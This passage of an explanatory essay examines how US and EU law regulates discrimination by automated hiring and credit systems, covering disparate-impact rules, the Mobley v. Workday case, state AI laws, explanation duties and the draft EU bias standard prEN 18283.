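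Correcting a faulty label is easier to defend. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of the cost of care, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose. The new label was also a better measure of who needed help, so a developer could justify the change without mentioning race.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion says that almost every employment practice has an adverse impact on some group, so the guidelines bring race into nearly every decision. The first claim is true if any difference between groups counts, but it is open to some doubt under a stricter test. By the test that Bommasani and colleagues applied to pymetrics, only about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants, though other tools may do worse.

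The doctrine can also protect majorities, as the Office of Legal Counsel insists, citing the Supreme Court's reference in Griggs to any group, "minority or majority". In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, several language models favored Black candidates and women over others with the same résumé. If such a system screened out white or male applicants, they could use the same statistics to challenge it.

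### Disparate impact in credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation B. From 1977 that regulation recognized an "effects test", which allowed claims based on unjustified disparities, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test, the federal rule that had given lenders the clearest reason to check their results.

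The bureau bases its argument on the text of the statute, which it concluded "does not authorize disparate-impact liability", according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*. It kept the ban on disparate treatment. Title VII has had explicit language about disparate impact since 1991, and the credit statute has nothing similar. Opponents rely on the legislative history that Regulation B used to cite, and on decades of agreement among Congress, courts and regulators. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

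The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, a more direct way to change outcomes. These programs let a lender offer loans designed for people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists new conditions on them among the rule's three main changes, along with a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

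The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a civil rights group, sued in May, arguing that the rule "opens the door to widespread discrimination". Its fellow plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for disparities and so have a commercial interest in the case. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, the loser will probably appeal, and the case could reach the Supreme Court, where the bureau might well win.

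Lenders have to follow the new regulation until a court decides, but they still have some reasons to test. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. State law can also matter, as Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts showed.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit about automated hiring does not depend on federal agencies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that companies using its platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software during the period in question.

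On June 22, 2026, two weeks after the Title VII opinion, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the disputed claims. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover applicants outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the law could cover them, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain. These rulings allow the claims to continue, but no court has found that the software discriminated.

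Workday's public defense combines two of the approaches. The company says that its technology considers job qualifications and not protected traits, which is a statement about inputs, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. In one of the surviving claims, the plaintiffs allege that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. Illness can cause a gap, but so can raising children, studying or losing a job. Workday's statement about inputs could therefore be true even if the software disadvantages disabled applicants.

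The case also shows that much of the law lies outside the Title VII dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats classifications by age less strictly than those by race. Disability law separately bans requirements that tend to screen out disabled people and are not related to the job. Age and disability claims could go forward even if courts accepted everything in the June opinion.

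### State laws on automated decisions

Several states have written rules for automated systems, and most combine approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against workers, which is a test of results. The same law prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, which is a rule about an input. Employers must also tell people that they use AI. The zip code ban is easy to understand and check, but Gillis's tests of other inputs suggest that it may achieve little.

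California's civil rights regulations for employment have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep related records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test even though federal agencies have lost interest. Separate California privacy rules require businesses to notify people about automated systems that make significant decisions about them, and to provide information about those systems on request. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply.

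Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, focused on procedure. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with measures such as impact assessments. "Reasonable care" can suit many kinds of system, but a company can't be sure in advance what will satisfy it. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while it considered changes. Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reports that Connecticut has since enacted its own AI legislation and that one Midwestern jurisdiction is considering what could be the country's strictest auditing rules.

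In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. He argued in the order that Colorado's law might force models to give false results to avoid a disparate impact. That can happen when a label is accurate and a developer distorts the predictions to equalize them, but not in cases like the health algorithm, whose original predictions were misleading about need. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so a company that operates nationally may have to keep testing for the states that require it.

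### Bans on protected inputs

Rules against using protected characteristics have firmer support. Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid disparate treatment, and the recent federal changes leave those bans in place. Supporters and opponents of disparate-impact liability agree that an employer should not reject someone because of her race.

Interpretations of the law differ on whether a developer may use race when building a model. Many of the lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues read the law strictly, to mean that race should play no part in the process. On a looser reading, developers may use race to check a model or correct its training data, as long as the finished model does not use it. Amsterdam did this with nationality when it reweighted its records. The strict reading is simpler to enforce, but it would stop a developer from correcting known errors, such as the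 one in Gillis's college example.

It is uncertain how the bans apply to proxies because, as Fagan found, there is no clear legal test for them. A legislature can avoid the problem by naming a proxy, as Illinois did. The claim about employment gaps in Mobley may lead a court to address proxies for disability.

### Duties to explain

Under Regulation B, US lenders must give a rejected applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The 2026 changes did not remove this duty, and federal credit law now relies more on it.

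The official commentary on the regulation lets lenders choose among methods for finding the reasons. They may compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those who barely passed, and report the inputs on which she fell furthest short. The choice can change the answer. Suppose an applicant is refused with the following points:

| Input | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who barely passed |
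|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 14 | 12 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 2 points short on income and 4 on length of residence, so the main reason is her length of residence. Compared with those who barely passed, she is 4 points short on income and 2 on residence, so the main reason is her income. A letter giving either reason would be lawful. An applicant told the first might stay where she is for another two years, while one told the second might look for better-paid work.

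European law gives people a broader right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the method of changing a person's details described earlier.

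The court also ruled that a company can't decide alone what to withhold as a trade secret. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that develop high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. These companies must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and keep technical documentation for regulators. People can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in a decision that significantly affects them. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind until December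 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late.

An explanation has a limited purpose in all these laws. It can help an applicant correct an error or understand a refusal, but it covers only her own case. She can't learn from it whether the lender refuses her group more often, and she may need help from a regulator or a campaign group to find out.

### The approaches compared as regulation

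Regulators also have to consider how each approach works when a company would prefer not to comply.

| | Outcome targets | Rules | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive personal data | Each person's group, or an estimate of it | None to ban an input, but needed to find proxies | Needed to study groups, but not to explain one decision |
| Trade secrets | Decisions are usually enough | List of inputs and steps | Often the model, code or training data |
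| Main cost | Collecting group data and following results | Justifying inputs, and some lost accuracy | Skilled inspectors and secure access |
| Easiest evasion | Pool the results or pick a favorable measure | Use a permitted proxy | Give a plausible but incomplete explanation |
| Clarity in advance | High if the law sets a measure and a limit | High for named inputs, low for proxies | Low, unless the law says which reasons are acceptable |

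Limited access to sensitive data is the most serious practical obstacle to outcome targets. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organizations generally may not process data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. The AI Act creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. Developers who use the exception must limit access to the data, keep it secure and delete it afterward. The exception exists because a company can't test for ethnic discrimination without some information about ethnicity, but people who have suffered discrimination may have good reasons not to provide it.

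US policy on such data is moving in the opposite direction. Since 1966 large employers have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, and the EEOC has used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending this report and several related ones. It voted 2–1 on December 8 to stop requiring the employers' reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency estimated that its proposal would save $278.4 million a year, mostly by reducing paperwork for employers and public bodies, and argued that collecting such data without a specific allegation may violate the Constitution, according to Ogletree Deakins.

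Those reports covered employees and not applicants, so they could not show whether a particular hiring tool was fair, but they could help investigators decide which employers to examine. Without them, investigators will depend more on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know how others fared.

The cost of producing evidence can fall on companies or on the people affected. The EEOC's guidelines listed 34 essential items of documentation for a study linking test scores to job performance, and the Office of Legal Counsel reasonably asks how a typical employer could manage them. Its proposal would move the cost to the worker, who would need statistics and expert help to prove both the cause of a gap and the existence of an equally effective alternative. A vendor with hundreds of clients could spread the cost of a study among them, while a single applicant could share the cost only by joining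 a large suit like Mobley.

A ban on a named input gives the clearest notice but is the easiest rule to get around. A numerical limit such as the four-fifths rule is nearly as clear, though a company may adjust its behavior to the number. Neither New York City's Local Law 144 nor the AI Act sets such a limit. European standards bodies are now drafting an intermediate approach that would require each developer to set its own limit before testing.

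### The draft European standard on bias

The AI Act states what developers must achieve, and technical standards describe how they can do it. Regulators presume that a system built to an officially recognized standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary in principle, but a company that doesn't follow one must prove compliance another way. The first standard under the Act, on quality management, gained official recognition in October 2026. In the same month, a draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment.

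*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what the draft would require. The developer first identifies the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It then chooses and justifies a measure for each risk and sets how much error it will tolerate. It makes these decisions before testing and records them in a "bias profile", part of the system's technical documentation. According to the draft, no system can do best on every measure at once.

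Napolitano's example of a hiring tool shows how much the result depends on the profile. Two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group and 10% of the rest. It recommends 40 + 5 = 45 people from the first group and 16 + 8 = 24 from the second. A developer that chose equal error rates would report no gap. One that chose equal selection rates would report a gap of 21 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.53. One that chose predictive parity would find that 89% of the tool's recommendations were correct in the first group and 67% in the second.

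Under the draft, a developer has to show that its system is acceptable, and may not presume so until someone proves otherwise. This matters when samples are small. Suppose the developer tolerates a gap of 5 points in true positive rates and finds a gap of 2 points, with rates of around 80%. If it tested 200 qualified people from each group, the standard error is about 4 points, and the true gap could plausibly be as large as

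2 + 1.645 × 4 = 8.6 points

so the test has not shown that the gap is within the limit. With 2,000 people from each group, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the upper figure to 4.1, and the system passes. The significance test used in many US audits works the other way around. It would find no significant gap in the small sample, and a developer might report that as good news.

The draft would require developers to test a system's data and outputs but only recommend that they test its real-world effects. This gap matters because a developer could meet the requirements and still miss a failure like the one in Amsterdam's pilot.

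### Who should decide what fairness means

There is a reasonable case for leaving choices like these to technical bodies and the developers who follow their standards. A missed diagnosis and a missed job interview do different kinds of harm, so the right measure depends on the use, and a legislature can't set a tolerance for every system. Statisticians know how many people a test needs and which measures conflict. A shared method also makes results easier to compare. Requiring developers to choose a measure before testing stops them from trying six and reporting the one their system passed.

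The argument against this is that the most important part of the choice is not technical. Statistical training does not equip a developer to decide whether equal error rates matter more than equal selection rates in the hiring example. Legislators have left that question to the standards body, which under the draft leaves it to the developer. The developer has a commercial interest in choosing a measure that its product already meets, and would have to justify the choice only to the authorities.

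Napolitano objects mainly to this secrecy. People affected by a system have some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which measure its developer chose, what biases the developer found or how much error it accepted. Developers also assess most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare themselves, with no outside audit required before use. Someone then has to suspect a problem and investigate it, as campaigners did with Facebook's job ads. The SCHUFA case, an earlier dispute about credit scoring, reached the EU's highest court only because a person who had been refused credit challenged the decision.

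Legislatures have the best claim to decide which traits deserve protection and whether unintended harm should count, because voters can replace their members. Congress made such a decision in 1991, when it restored the employer's burden of proof after the Supreme Court had weakened it. But legislators often agree on a general word such as "discrimination" because they disagree about the details, which courts and agencies then supply. The Supreme Court did so in Griggs, and federal agencies built on that decision for decades before reversing their position in 2025 and 2026. A lender's duties under the credit statute therefore changed without any change to its text.

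Courts can correct an agency that misreads a statute, and since 2024 US judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must hear both sides and give public reasons, which companies and standards committees don't have to do. But they decide after the harm has happened, on the facts of one dispute, so they are better placed to rule that an employer's justification is too weak than to choose a tolerance for systems in general.

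The people affected usually have the least influence over these choices, although they have the most direct interest in them. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop age as an input but could not stop the project. Such consultation can reveal objections that a metric would miss, but a council of 15 can't speak for every welfare applicant, and applicants may want different things. A group whose members are often refused wrongly may prefer equal true positive rates, while taxpayers may care more about whether the flags are correct.

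The draft could divide these roles more sensibly. Standards bodies are well suited to deciding how to measure a gap and how much data a test needs. For uses as consequential as welfare or hiring, elected bodies could decide which errors a system must not distribute unequally, after hearing from the people it will assess. Where they leave the choice to a developer, publishing the main parts of the bias profile would reveal few trade secrets, since a measure and a tolerance reveal little about how a model works. Applicants could then object to the measure before the system rejects them.
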